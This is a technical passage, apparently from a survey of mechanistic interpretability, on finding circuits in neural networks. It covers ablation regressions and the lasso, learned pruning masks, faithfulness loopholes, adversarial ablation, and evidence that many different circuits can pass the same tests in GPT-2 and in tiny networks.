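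With $p=0.9$, the same OR gate appears one-ninth as important as the AND gate, because the other copy is nearly always intact. A penalty widens the gap between $p=0.5$ and $p=0.9$. The lasso keeps a component only if $p(1-p)\,|\beta_j|$ exceeds $\lambda$. For the OR gate, this quantity is 0.125 at $p=0.5$ and 0.009 at $p=0.9$, so a $\lambda$ between those values keeps both copies in the first design and deletes both in the second. The minimum-signal condition applies here too, but the researcher's choice of masks determines the size of the signal.

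With $k$ redundant copies (an OR gate), the coefficient of each copy is $(1-p)^{k-1}$, which shrinks as $k$ grows. For an AND gate with $k$ inputs, the coefficient is $p^{k-1}$. When $k=5$, both are 0.06 at $p=0.5$, but at $p=0.9$ the AND coefficient is 0.66 and the OR coefficient is 0.0001. Lowering $p$ raises the coefficients of redundant copies but lowers those of parts in long chains where every part is necessary, so no single value of $p$ is best for both.

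One clear advantage of random masks over testing components one at a time is that they give the dormant backup $Q$ the same coefficient as its primary $P$, because when $x = 1$ the output under each mask matches the OR column exactly.

### What the regression estimates, and what it costs

Each coefficient measures how much keeping a component changes the output, averaged over the chosen distribution of ablations to the other components. As $p$ approaches 1, this becomes the effect of removing the component from the full network, and as $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the effect of restoring the component to a network with every other component ablated. At $p=1/2$, every subset of the other components counts equally, and the average is the Banzhaf value from game theory. Because a component has no single importance independent of the ablations, two researchers who use different mask distributions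 can get different supports from the same network without either making a mistake.

The low values of $p$ that reveal copies can also leave the network unable to do the task. At $p=1/2$, a typical mask removes 72 of GPT-2's 144 heads. If the remaining heads can't do the task, the regression describes a network that nobody uses. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, stay much closer to the intact network by removing only 5 or 10 percent of the components at a time. They still warn that ablation isn't the same as removal, because it shifts the remaining activity away from anything the network normally produces.

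Their method fits an ordinary least-squares regression for each example. It used 50,000 runs for an image classifier with 2,306 components and 100,000 for one with 22,720. In the larger classifier, the fitted coefficients predicted the results of new random ablations with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.34 for effects measured by removing one component at a time. The coefficients are also useful for editing. Removing eight of the 22,720 components cut accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66 to 20 percent and left overall accuracy intact. These results show that an additive model can predict the effects of ablations like those it was fitted to, but not that it has found the mechanism.

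A lasso needs far fewer runs if only a few components matter. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) assume that few components matter and that their effects roughly add up, and they treat interactions as noise. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, 100 masks were enough to find five heads whose removal lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by about 41 points. With 300 masks, the drop was 52 points. A greedy search that removed heads one by one produced a drop of 55 points but took 5,120 evaluations.

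The method is much less reliable for listing every head that matters. Bair and colleagues compared its top ten heads with the top ten from single ablations, and even with 300 masks only about 27 percent matched. They explain that two heads account for most of the effect and the rest are hard to rank. The comparison list can also miss heads that matter, because single ablations can't detect heads that duplicate each other.

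Copies are also hard to detect with few masks. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) fits a lasso to 200 masks that each remove about 5 percent of 1,152 heads. About one mask in 400 removes both heads of a given pair, so there is roughly a 60 percent chance that none of the 200 does. If the two heads are exact copies, the data then show no effect from either. The paper calls its additive fit a ranking heuristic, which seems fair.

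The obvious remedy is to include interactions, but 1,024 heads have 523,776 pairs, not counting larger groups. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few interactions matter and searches for them with a sparse Fourier transform, which still takes about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found, in *ProxySPEX*, that when a group of inputs to a language model interacts strongly, its smaller subsets usually matter too. They therefore fit decision trees that build up interactions from simpler terms, which takes about a tenth as many runs. The method is weak when an interaction has no smaller terms beneath it, as with XOR at $p=1/2$.

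Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, three layers at a time. When they used the results to decide which heads to delete, the pruned models answered history questions more accurately than models pruned with a lasso. Interactions between heads, mostly within a layer, accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers. Bair and colleagues did about as well as ProxySPEX at finding heads whose removal breaks the model's mathematical ability, without modelling interactions. The two results are compatible because removing a few heads with large separate effects is enough to break a capability, while safe pruning requires knowing which heads can't be removed together.

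### What replaces the missing activity

All of these calculations take "removed" as given. In practice something has to replace the component's activity, and Ahmad and colleagues give a way to compare the options. Take two matched prompts with opposite answers. Let $a$ be the component's activity on the current prompt, $a'$ its activity on the other, and $c$ the midpoint between them. Any replacement value $v$ then amounts to a dose

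$$d(v)=\frac{2(c-v)}{a'-a}$$

of the component's signal. The normal value is a dose of 1, the other prompt's value is −1, and the midpoint, which favours neither answer, is 0.

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 on a true statement and 2 on the paired false one. On a scale where a dose of +1 leaves the activity unchanged and −1 replaces it with the activity on the other statement, setting the neuron to zero on the true statement is a dose of −5, far past its activity on the false statement. Setting it to zero on the false statement is a dose of +5, which exaggerates the signal the ablation was supposed to remove. Replacing the activity with its average over a balanced set of prompts gives a dose near 0 overall, though not for every pair. Replacing it with the activity from another random prompt can give any value in the neuron's usual range.

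*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Yavuz picked 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B for their effect under zero ablation on ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities, then measured all 4,096 subsets. The results were clean by the usual standards. Zeroing the whole group lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The individual neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive ($R^2 = 0.99$), and the group had nearly the same effect on new questions.

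Then Yavuz gave the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions, and the preference hardly changed. The neurons' typical activity was 2.53, with a typical variation of only 0.12 between questions. Zero ablation had its effect because it removed their average activity. The model depends on these neurons, but there is no evidence that they carry information specific to Paris.

Zero ablation can still be the right choice. Replacing a component's activations with values from other questions about capitals preserves whatever those questions have in common, so it can't reveal a component that handles the question format. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on attention heads in reasoning models, mean ablation barely distinguished two groups of heads, since ablating either one lowered a benchmark score from about 60 to about 50. The replacement values have to suit the research question,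 because a search under zero ablation may return parts that keep the network functioning, while a search with values from similar prompts will tend to leave those parts out.

### Disjoint groups that change the same answer

Yavuz's second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they had on the first-step question, in this case "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" The model then preferred the intermediate answer in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Randomly chosen neurons never had this effect.

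The full group was rarely necessary. Depending on the question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had between one and eight neurons. For some of the questions that the full group flipped, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer alone. This was true of 3 of 10 questions for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. A search that penalizes every included neuron would return one of these subsets and miss the other.

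Changing either of these disjoint subsets is enough to lose the answer "Scar", so they behave like the inputs to an AND gate. They are easy to mistake for copies, but if they were, changing only one would leave "Scar" in place. For the new answer, "Simba", they behave like the inputs to an OR gate, since either subset can produce it. Whether the parts count as alternatives or as joint requirements therefore depends on which answer one is explaining.

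These neurons may not form a gate. An additive model fits the subset effects well in all three models ($R^2$ of 0.84 to 0.90), and additive effects alone can produce disjoint subsets. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for "Scar" by 0.5. If the preference starts at 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the 12 neurons include two separate sets of five. If it starts at 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. Yavuz found disjoint subsets for 13 of 15 questions where the initial preference was below 4, but for only 4 of 13 where it was higher, which matches this pattern. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the data, and the study covers only small models and preselected neurons. But if the pattern holds, much of this apparent redundancy reflects how close the model was to changing its answer.

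## Learning a mask over the network

Yavuz could measure every subset of 12 neurons, but GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, too many to measure every subset. Mask methods instead give each gate an adjustable parameter and train these parameters by gradient descent while keeping the network's own weights fixed.

### How a switch gets a slope

Like the ℓ0 count, a gate that has to be 0 or 1 gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Edge Pruning gets around this by training with random gates that can be partly open. For a gate with parameter $\theta$, each training step draws random noise $\varepsilon$ and computes

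$$s=\mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta+\varepsilon),\qquad z=\min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,s-0.1)\big).$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The second formula stretches that range slightly at both ends, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so the gate $z$ is sometimes exactly 0 or 1 and otherwise in between. The mismatch and the number of open gates, averaged over the noise, both change smoothly with $\theta$, so they have a slope.

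*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiscoGP, a method that keeps each gate fully on or off. It computes a similar noisy score $s$ and opens the gate if $s$ is above 0.5, but calculates the gradient as if the gate's value had been $s$ itself. This "straight-through" gradient is not exact, but it usually points in a useful direction, and the network always runs with the on-or-off mask that the researcher wants in the end.

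Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, also combine hard gates with a substitute slope. To make the network easier to take apart, they first train transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models), so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Then they prune the model for one simple task at a time, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit for that task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits are about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

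### What each loss rewards

| | Edge Pruning | DiscoGP | Pruning of weight-sparse models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gate controls | an edge, or everything a component writes | a weight or an edge | a neuron, an attention channel, or one channel of a layer's input or output |
| Mismatch | KL divergence from the full network | −log probability of the full network's top answer | −log probability of the correct answer |
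| Removed activity becomes | its value on an altered prompt | zero | its mean over the training text |
| Size | distance from a target sparsity | average openness of the gates | number of open gates |

Edge Pruning doesn't fix the price of an edge in advance. If $t$ is the target sparsity and $q$ the current one, its size term is

$$\lambda_1(t-q)+\lambda_2(t-q)^2.$$

Training adjusts the gates to lower the total loss and adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to raise it, so the penalty on edges grows for as long as the circuit is too large. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports that edge gates alone had trouble reaching high sparsity, so the method adds a gate for each component that can shut off all its outgoing edges at once. On IOI with many sentence templates, the method needed 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method for the same faithfulness. It also scaled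 to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, and 0.04 percent of them were enough to match the full model on Boolean expressions.

The choice of mismatch affects which circuits count as good. Suppose the full network gives the right one of two answers a probability of 0.6. A circuit that gives it 0.99 has a KL divergence of about 1.2 from the network, while a circuit that also gives it 0.6 has a divergence of zero. The other two losses reverse this order, giving the first circuit a loss of 0.01 and the second a loss of 0.51. DiscoGP and the pruning of weight-sparse models therefore reward a circuit for doing the task better than the network does.

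DiscoGP's objective has one more term, which pushes the rest of the network towards chance accuracy once the circuit is removed. On IOI, its circuit had 100 percent accuracy with 2 percent of the edges and 1.8 percent of the weights, and the rest of the network scored 49 percent, about chance. This term makes it harder to leave out a second route to the answer, but a mask can satisfy it without including the whole route. If $C_2$ in the OR network is a chain of 100 components, a circuit made of $C_1$ and just one component of the chain is faithful, and the rest of the network can't do the task because removing that component breaks the chain.

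An ACDC circuit of similar size was only 52 percent accurate on IOI when removed edges were set to zero. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that patching is too lenient. They point out that activity on altered IOI prompts has a cosine similarity of 0.996 to the original activity, so a patched edge may still carry information about the task. But an altered prompt that differs only in the key words should produce nearly the same activity, apart from the information under test. ACDC also chose its edges while the removed ones were patched, and setting those to zero instead makes a different network.

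### Why the lasso theorem doesn't carry over

The theorems about support recovery for the lasso don't apply to a penalized search over gates, even though the search closely resembles the lasso. A linear approximation is enough to show why.

Suppose each part of the network adds a fixed amount to the output on a given input, whatever the other parts do. Let $c_{ij}$ be the amount that part $j$ adds on input $i$, and let $m_j$ be its gate. The full network has every gate at 1, so a circuit with gates $m$ misses its output by $\sum_j c_{ij}-\sum_j c_{ij}m_j$. With squared error and a penalty on the gates, the search minimizes

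$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\sum_j c_{ij}\cdot 1-\sum_j c_{ij}\,m_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j m_j .$$

This is a lasso in which the contributions are the data and the gates are the coefficients. (In the regressions on random ablations, the masks were the data and the effects were the unknowns.) The response is the sum of all the contributions, each multiplied by 1, so the true coefficient vector is all ones, which is not sparse.

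All the variables in this problem generated the data, so support recovery would mean keeping every gate open. The irrepresentable condition limits how well the true variables predict the irrelevant ones, so it places no restriction when there are no irrelevant variables. The theorems give conditions under which the lasso finds a small set of variables that generated the data, but here the penalty favors a subset of those variables that adds up to the same total.

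A mask matches the network exactly when

$$\sum_{j\ \text{removed}} c_{ij}=0\quad\text{for every input } i.$$

A mask can meet this requirement either by removing only parts that contribute nothing on any input, as the researcher hopes, or by removing parts that do contribute but whose effects happen to cancel.

For example, five parts might contribute 3, 2, −2, 1 and −1 to the output on input A, for a total of 3. Of the 32 possible subsets, five match that total exactly. On input B, the same parts contribute 1, 2, −2, 1 and 1, again for a total of 3.

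| Parts kept | Total on A | Total on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2, 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| All five | 3 | 3 |

With input A alone, the smallest matching circuit is part 1. Adding the second input changes it to parts 2 and 4, so the two circuits share no parts. Every part contributes something on both inputs, but the new circuit leaves out the part that contributes most on A.

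More inputs remove accidental matches. Suppose the parts contribute 2, 1, −1, 1 and 1 on a third input, for a total of 4. Parts 2 and 4 now add up to 2, and the only matches left are the full network and the combination of parts 1, 4 and 5. But parts 2 and 3 cancel on all three inputs. If they cancel on every input, adding more inputs won't make the search keep them.

A richer output target works like extra inputs, because every number the circuit must reproduce adds an equation. A logit difference gives one equation per prompt. GPT-2 small computes its logits from a vector of 768 numbers, so matching all the logits can give up to 768 independent equations per prompt. KL divergence uses the whole output distribution, but it puts little weight on words to which the network assigns very low probability.

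Loosening the tolerance so that the total may be off by 1 on both A and B raises the number of matching subsets from three to ten, and part 2 alone is then enough. A loss that only rewards the right answer is looser still in one direction, because a total above 3 scores better than 3. Parts 1 and 2 alone give 5 on A and 3 on B, so under this loss they score better than the full network.

Contributions in a real network aren't whole numbers, so exact coincidences are rare and the tolerance matters a great deal. Suppose one subset in 1,000 satisfies each equation at a given tolerance. It would then take about 3,260 independent equations to bring the expected number of accidental matches among subsets of GPT-2's edges below one. Prompts built from a few templates are far from independent, so thousands of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent equations. With enough equations to rule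 out every accident, the only exact match left may be the full network without its idle parts, in which case any smaller circuit matches only because of the tolerance.

### Thirty nodes for a nonsense task

Real networks are not additive, which gives a mask even more freedom. When the mask removes an early part, the later parts receive different inputs and may do things they never do in the full network. A replication posted on LessWrong tested for this in weight-sparse transformers trained on simple stories. It first reproduced the main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones, on two of three tasks and more weakly on the third. It then tested whether the circuits were faithful.

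In one task, the model sees "when", a name and an action, and must continue with "he" or "she". The replication replaced these answers with nonsense ones, "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough to get the loss below 0.05, which means the nonsense answer typically had a probability of over 95 percent. The real task needed about 10 nodes. It's somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needs a larger circuit, but the unpruned model had no reason to learn this rule, so the search must have assembled a mechanism from parts that do other things.

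The circuits for real tasks had similar problems. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly to the name when it predicts the pronoun. The pruned circuit for that task contains none of the nodes that direct this attention, so the head spreads its attention evenly over all the words. The circuit still gives the right answer, but it uses a different mechanism from the full model. It relies on the nodes that the search kept for copying information, which are active on names and hardly active on anything else.

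Individual nodes also played different roles in the pruned and full models. One responded negatively to female names in the pruned model and positively to male names in the full one. Another separated questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question. Someone who labelled these nodes from their activity in the pruned model would have misdescribed their roles in the full one.

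The clearest failure came from a simplified IOI task with prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". The two names had opposite genders in every prompt used for pruning, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second name's. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model gives the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender prompts (counting only "him" and "her"), so it must mostly rely on the first name.

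The replication pruned this model 100 times with different starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the right pronoun almost no probability on the same-gender prompts. In these cases, the search had found the rule that the model doesn't rely on. As in the five-part example, both rules fit the training prompts equally well, so the result depended on the starting point.

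Gao and colleagues discuss part of this worry. They acknowledge that mean ablation can push a network into unusual states, but argue that this should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That is probably true of a mask chosen at random, but the search looks through a huge number of masks for ones that help, so it selects for those rare cases. Gao and colleagues also report that circuits had much more trouble passing a stricter test, which replaces removed activity with values drawn at random from ordinary text.

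The replication replaced removed activity with zeros rather than means, because zeros usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss. Its author later thought this may have been a mistake and that means might have given more faithful circuits, with around 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The replication's failures therefore don't directly apply to the published circuits. But a researcher who picks whichever ablation gives the smallest circuit at a given loss may be picking the one that is easiest to exploit.

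### The normalization loophole

Pruned circuits can also cheat through normalization. Before a transformer computes its logits, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose ten nodes in the full model each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and everything else in the stream has size 100. After rescaling, the right answer's share is

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2+100^2}}\approx 0.1 .$$

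If pruning keeps one of the ten nodes and reduces everything else to size 10, the share is the same, $1/\sqrt{1^2+10^2}$. One node appears to have as much effect as ten, but only because the mask removed most of everything else. The replication did find that the stream was smaller in pruned models.

One fix is to record the scaling factors in the full model and use the same ones in the circuit. With this change, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They did better on the same-gender IOI prompts in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one. The replication tuned the search settings only once for each model and task and then used them for all 100 runs, so luck in the tuning could explain the difference. The fix seems right in principle, but it doesn't reliably produce faithful circuits.

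Gao and colleagues fit a scale and a shift to the final logits after pruning because their pruned models often have badly calibrated probabilities. They say it's unclear whether this is justified in general.

### Masks on random networks

The result on the nonsense task shouldn't have been a complete surprise. The lottery ticket hypothesis of 2019 says that a large, randomly initialized network contains small subnetworks that can match the whole network's accuracy when trained. Later work on image classifiers left the random weights unchanged, learned only which ones to keep, and still got good performance. Choosing a mask is therefore a form of training, and a mask with millions of gates can hold a lot of information about a task.

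That suggests running the same search, as a control, on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Any accuracy it reaches there can't come from anything the original network learned. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) ran this control with DiscoGP on two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*. For the full models, they trained a small classifier on top of the frozen network. In the random control, the network and the classifier both had fixed random weights, so only the mask was trained.

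| Test accuracy | Full model | Mask on trained weights | Mask on random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, voiced or unvoiced | 94.1% | 96.9% | 86.5% |
| HuBERT, 15 vowels | 79.8% | 89.2% | 77.3% |
| HuBERT, 24 consonants | 78.2% | 79.4% | 57.4% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, 15 vowels | 55.3% | 85.6% | 74.3% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, 24 consonants | 48.1% | 81.2% | 57.6% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, fake speech | 92.0% | 88.7% | 89.0% |

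Masks on trained weights usually did better than masks on random ones, and Wei and colleagues conclude that the circuits reflect computation that the models learned in pretraining. The gap supports this conclusion, but masks on random weights also did very well. Guessing among 15 vowels would be right about 7 percent of the time, and on HuBERT a mask on random weights improved on that by roughly 86 percent as much as a mask on trained weights did. On fake speech, Wav2Vec 2.0's pretraining made no difference.

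The first two columns show that masking raised Wav2Vec's accuracy on vowels 30 points above the full model's. This gain is also a warning, because a faithful circuit should reproduce the full model's mistakes as well as its successes. Wei and colleagues suggest that the mask may work like fine-tuning, because it adds trainable parameters, and may also remove noisy signals. Either way, high accuracy alone is weak evidence of how the original model did the task.

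DiscoGP has a gate for every weight, which gives it far more freedom to build a new mechanism than a search over GPT-2's 32,491 edges. The random control's results would probably be weaker with fewer gates, but a researcher can measure this. The nonsense task is a useful second control because it keeps the trained weights and tests whether the mask can produce a behaviour the network doesn't have.

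### Is sparse training at fault?

The replication attributes the problem to the pruning algorithm rather than to sparse training, which seems fair. A model with few connections may well have simpler mechanisms even if a particular search misidentifies them. We don't yet know whether a stricter search would still find smaller circuits in the sparse model than in a dense one, and the replication suggests checking this next.

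The best evidence for the published circuits comes from predictions about the full model. One task is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it is nested. In the circuit, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. If the full model works this way, a very long nested list should dilute the signal and make the model close it with a single bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the unpruned model makes this mistake, as do dense models of similar ability. They could also get the unpruned model to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment beforehand. Researchers would be unlikely to predict either error from a mask whose components only happened to solve the task.

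### Leaving the other parts partly on

An ordinary mask search switches off everything outside the circuit together, so the contributions of the removed parts only have to cancel as a group. A more general response is to require the output to stay the same when those parts are on, off or partly on in any combination.

In the additive approximation, give each part $j$ outside the circuit a strength $r_j$ between 0 and 1. The error is then $\sum_j(1-r_j)\,c_j$. If the strengths are random and uniform, the expected squared error is

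$$\tfrac14\Big(\sum_j c_j\Big)^2+\tfrac1{12}\sum_j c_j^2 ,$$

with both sums over the parts outside the circuit. Cancellation makes the first term zero but can't reduce the second, which vanishes only if every part outside the circuit contributes nothing. For the circuit of parts 2 and 4 on input A, the removed contributions are 3, −2 and −1. The error with everything off is zero, but the expected squared error with random strengths is 14/12, or about 1.2. An adversary, meaning an optimizer that looks for the worst strengths, would turn off part 1 and leave parts 3 and 5 on. The output would fall from 3 to 0.

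Under this requirement, no proper subset of the five parts passes, even though parts 2 and 3 cancel on every input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) deliberately count two parts as important if they can be removed together but not separately. Their method, a form of parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, which are the parts. A second network learns to predict which parts matter at each word, and training tests its predictions by setting the other parts to both random and adversarially chosen strengths. In a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about 10,000 parts were in use, and the average word needed 205 of them.

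They then searched for the parts the model needs to predict "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives this word a probability of 0.586.

| Other parts during the search | Parts kept | "her", others off | "her", random strengths | "her", adversarial strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | under 0.0005 |
| Random strengths | 14 | | | under 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial strengths | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

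The six-part circuit looks like a success by the usual standard. One path carries the femaleness of "princess" forward, and in another the verb "lost" makes a pronoun more likely. The circuit also predicts "her" after "The lady lost". Its parts correspond almost exactly to the strongest ones in the 150-part circuit. So the ordinary search found some of the real mechanism, but it left out most of the parts that affect the answer, including those that suppress other answers.

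Random strengths weren't enough to fix this. The additive approximation suggests that this is because a random test adds up the squares of the contributions, which are tiny for small contributions. Suppose 10,000 parts each contribute 0.001, half of them positively and half negatively. Random strengths typically change the output by about 0.03, while an adversary that turns off only the positive parts changes it by 5.

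The same arithmetic shows how an adversary can be too strict. Those 10,000 contributions could be interference from mechanisms the model isn't using on this input, and most people wouldn't want them in the circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues make this argument too, and don't think complete robustness is desirable. When they evaluate the decomposition, they make the adversary use the same strengths on every text in a batch, so it has to find systematic faults instead of fitting the noise on one input. The circuits for "her" concern a single sentence, so this restriction probably gives little protection there. A probability under 0.0005 shows that some combination of the other parts can destroy the prediction, but not that all 150 parts contribute meaningfully to it.

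A second case gives better evidence, because it compares circuits with an intervention on the full model. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the parts that write the output of attention layer 1 (the second of four, counting from zero) at "v" lowers this to 0.015. Removing the same parts from the circuit found with an adversary gave a probability of 0.021 under adversarial strengths, but about 1.000 in the usual test, with the other parts off. The usual test's result was therefore far from the full model's. The adversarial result was close, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because an adversary lowers probabilities anyway.

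How robust a circuit looks also depends on how many optimization steps the adversary takes. The adversary for the "her" circuits took only four, both in the search and in the final test. Bushnaq and colleagues attacked their decomposition of the whole model for longer, and its KL divergence from the original rose from 0.8 after 20 steps to 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. They describe it as less robust than they would like. Adversarial ablation therefore exposes convenient cancellations, but current methods don't eliminate all of them, and nobody has a principled rule for when to stop searching for more.

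In a post announcing the work, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say their results cast some doubt on the subnetworks found by most other methods. This concern is reasonable for any search that tests a circuit only with the rest of the network turned off. But the direct evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model, with parts of an unusual kind. Another limitation, raised by a reader of the post, is that the method looks for parts that matter on only a few words, while the most important mechanisms may be active on many.

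A perfect adversary would test every combination of the excluded parts and so rule out circuits that depend on a cancellation, but it still couldn't distinguish between two mechanisms that each work alone. In the OR network, a circuit that contains only $C_1$ gives the right output however $C_2$ is changed, and a circuit that contains only $C_2$ is just as robust.

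## Different subgraphs that pass the same tests

People who search for circuits mostly write as though ties like the one in the OR network don't happen. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) collects phrases such as "the curve circuit" and "uncover the circuit" from well-known papers, none of which states that it assumes the circuit is unique. The usual workflow couldn't reveal that this assumption was false. As *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out, it takes a set of prompts and returns one circuit, without checking whether the network handles all the prompts in the same way. Chen and colleagues add that benchmarks also assume uniqueness when they score a circuit by how well it matches one planted answer or by how small it is.

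### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues tested the assumption on networks small enough to check every subgraph. One network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, computes XOR. They ran each of its subgraphs with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR without error.

They then tried to explain each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate that fit its activity. On average, 535.8 different assignments fit each circuit, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of one very small network.

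Some of these explanations differ only in the cutoff chosen between "off" and "on". In another XOR network they trained, the same neuron can count as NAND (off only when both inputs are 1) or as NOR (on only when both are 0). This can happen when a neuron has three levels of activity: highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. A low cutoff then gives NAND, and a high one gives NOR. Some of the 85 circuits are also duplicates, because adding an idle part to a working circuit gives another working circuit. But removing these duplicates would probably still leave many explanations.

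Interventions didn't settle which algorithm the network used. In a second approach, Méloux and colleagues proposed an algorithm first and then looked for neurons that carry its intermediate values. To test a match, they gave those neurons the activity they had on another input, made the same swap in the algorithm, and required the network and the algorithm to produce the same output every time. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

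The number of explanations grows quickly with width. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. These are underestimates, because the search skipped circuits that kept more than 70 percent of the network. Networks that computed two to four logic gates at once had fewer explanations than networks that computed one, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but there was no clear change beyond four. GPT-2 is far larger than these networks but also learns far more tasks, so it's hard to say whether it would have more explanations or fewer.

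Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that it should. A search with a sparsity penalty rejects an explanation for having a single extra node, and they question why that should decide between two completely different explanations.

### Two GPT-2 circuits that share 96 edges

The two IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 share 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the edges that appear in either circuit. That is only about twice as many as two random sets of the same sizes would share (about 46).

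These circuits differ more than two runs of the same search usually would, because the second search had an extra penalty for every edge it reused from the first. With different random seeds and no such penalty, two perfectly accurate circuits overlapped by 18.5 percent, so that figure is closer to the typical overlap and 4.1 percent is closer to the minimum. Measured by components instead of edges, the first pair overlaps by 64 percent, but that isn't much agreement, because each circuit uses about 70 percent of all components and random choices would overlap by about 54 percent.

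Chen and colleagues then ran the penalized search 20 times. The circuits averaged about 930 edges, and only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in any circuit appeared in all of them. That ratio, 0.15 percent, exaggerates the disagreement, because each extra run can only enlarge the union and shrink the intersection. The 11 shared edges are more informative, because 20 random sets that each cover 3 percent of the graph wouldn't be expected to share any. Those 11 edges alone also do IOI with over 90 percent accuracy. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that more runs don't lead to a common core therefore seems too strong for this task.

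They then searched these 11 edges for the smallest part that still works and found a chain of three edges with 86.7 percent accuracy. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. In the full network, cutting any one of the three edges leaves accuracy at 99.8 percent or more, but cutting any two lowers it to about 31 percent, well below chance.

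Chen and colleagues don't explain this pattern, which is strange for a chain. Once the last edge is cut, the head can no longer write directly to the output, so cutting the second edge as well should matter only through the few components after the head.

The head is one of the two negative name movers in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, so in the full network it works against the right answer. It may produce that answer alone because of how its attention changes. The three-edge circuit cuts the inputs that the head uses to decide where to attend, so the head probably attends equally to every word. It would then lower the score of the repeated name more than that of the name that occurs once, leaving the right name with the higher score. If this is correct, the smallest circuit for IOI solves the task by counting names, which is not how the full network uses that head.

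Chen and colleagues also banned all three edges and searched again. On IOI as a whole, the search found no circuit above 80 percent accuracy. It did find good ones after they split the prompts by the order of the names, and they take this as evidence that the core isn't essential. But the split makes the task easier, because the answer is always the first name in the sentence in one half and always the second in the other. A circuit can therefore copy a name by its position without detecting which name is repeated.

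### Are they independent mechanisms?

Chen and colleagues distinguish their circuits from backup heads. They argue that several IOI mechanisms are active at the same time in normal operation, and that each can support the task. If so, GPT-2 resembles the OR network.

Their own completeness test gives a different result. Removing the first of the two circuits lowers the network's accuracy to 46 percent, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remain, along with everything else outside the first. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, the network should still do the task.

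The three-edge chain is a likely reason. All 20 circuits contain it, and cutting only those three edges brings the full network down to 31 percent. Any circuit that includes the chain can therefore pass the completeness test, so passing is weak evidence about the circuit's other 900 or so edges. The circuits may differ mostly in how they support the chain when everything outside the circuit is set to zero.

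### A proof that low-overlap circuits exist

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem, which generalizes the coincidence of sums in the five-part example. It has three main premises.

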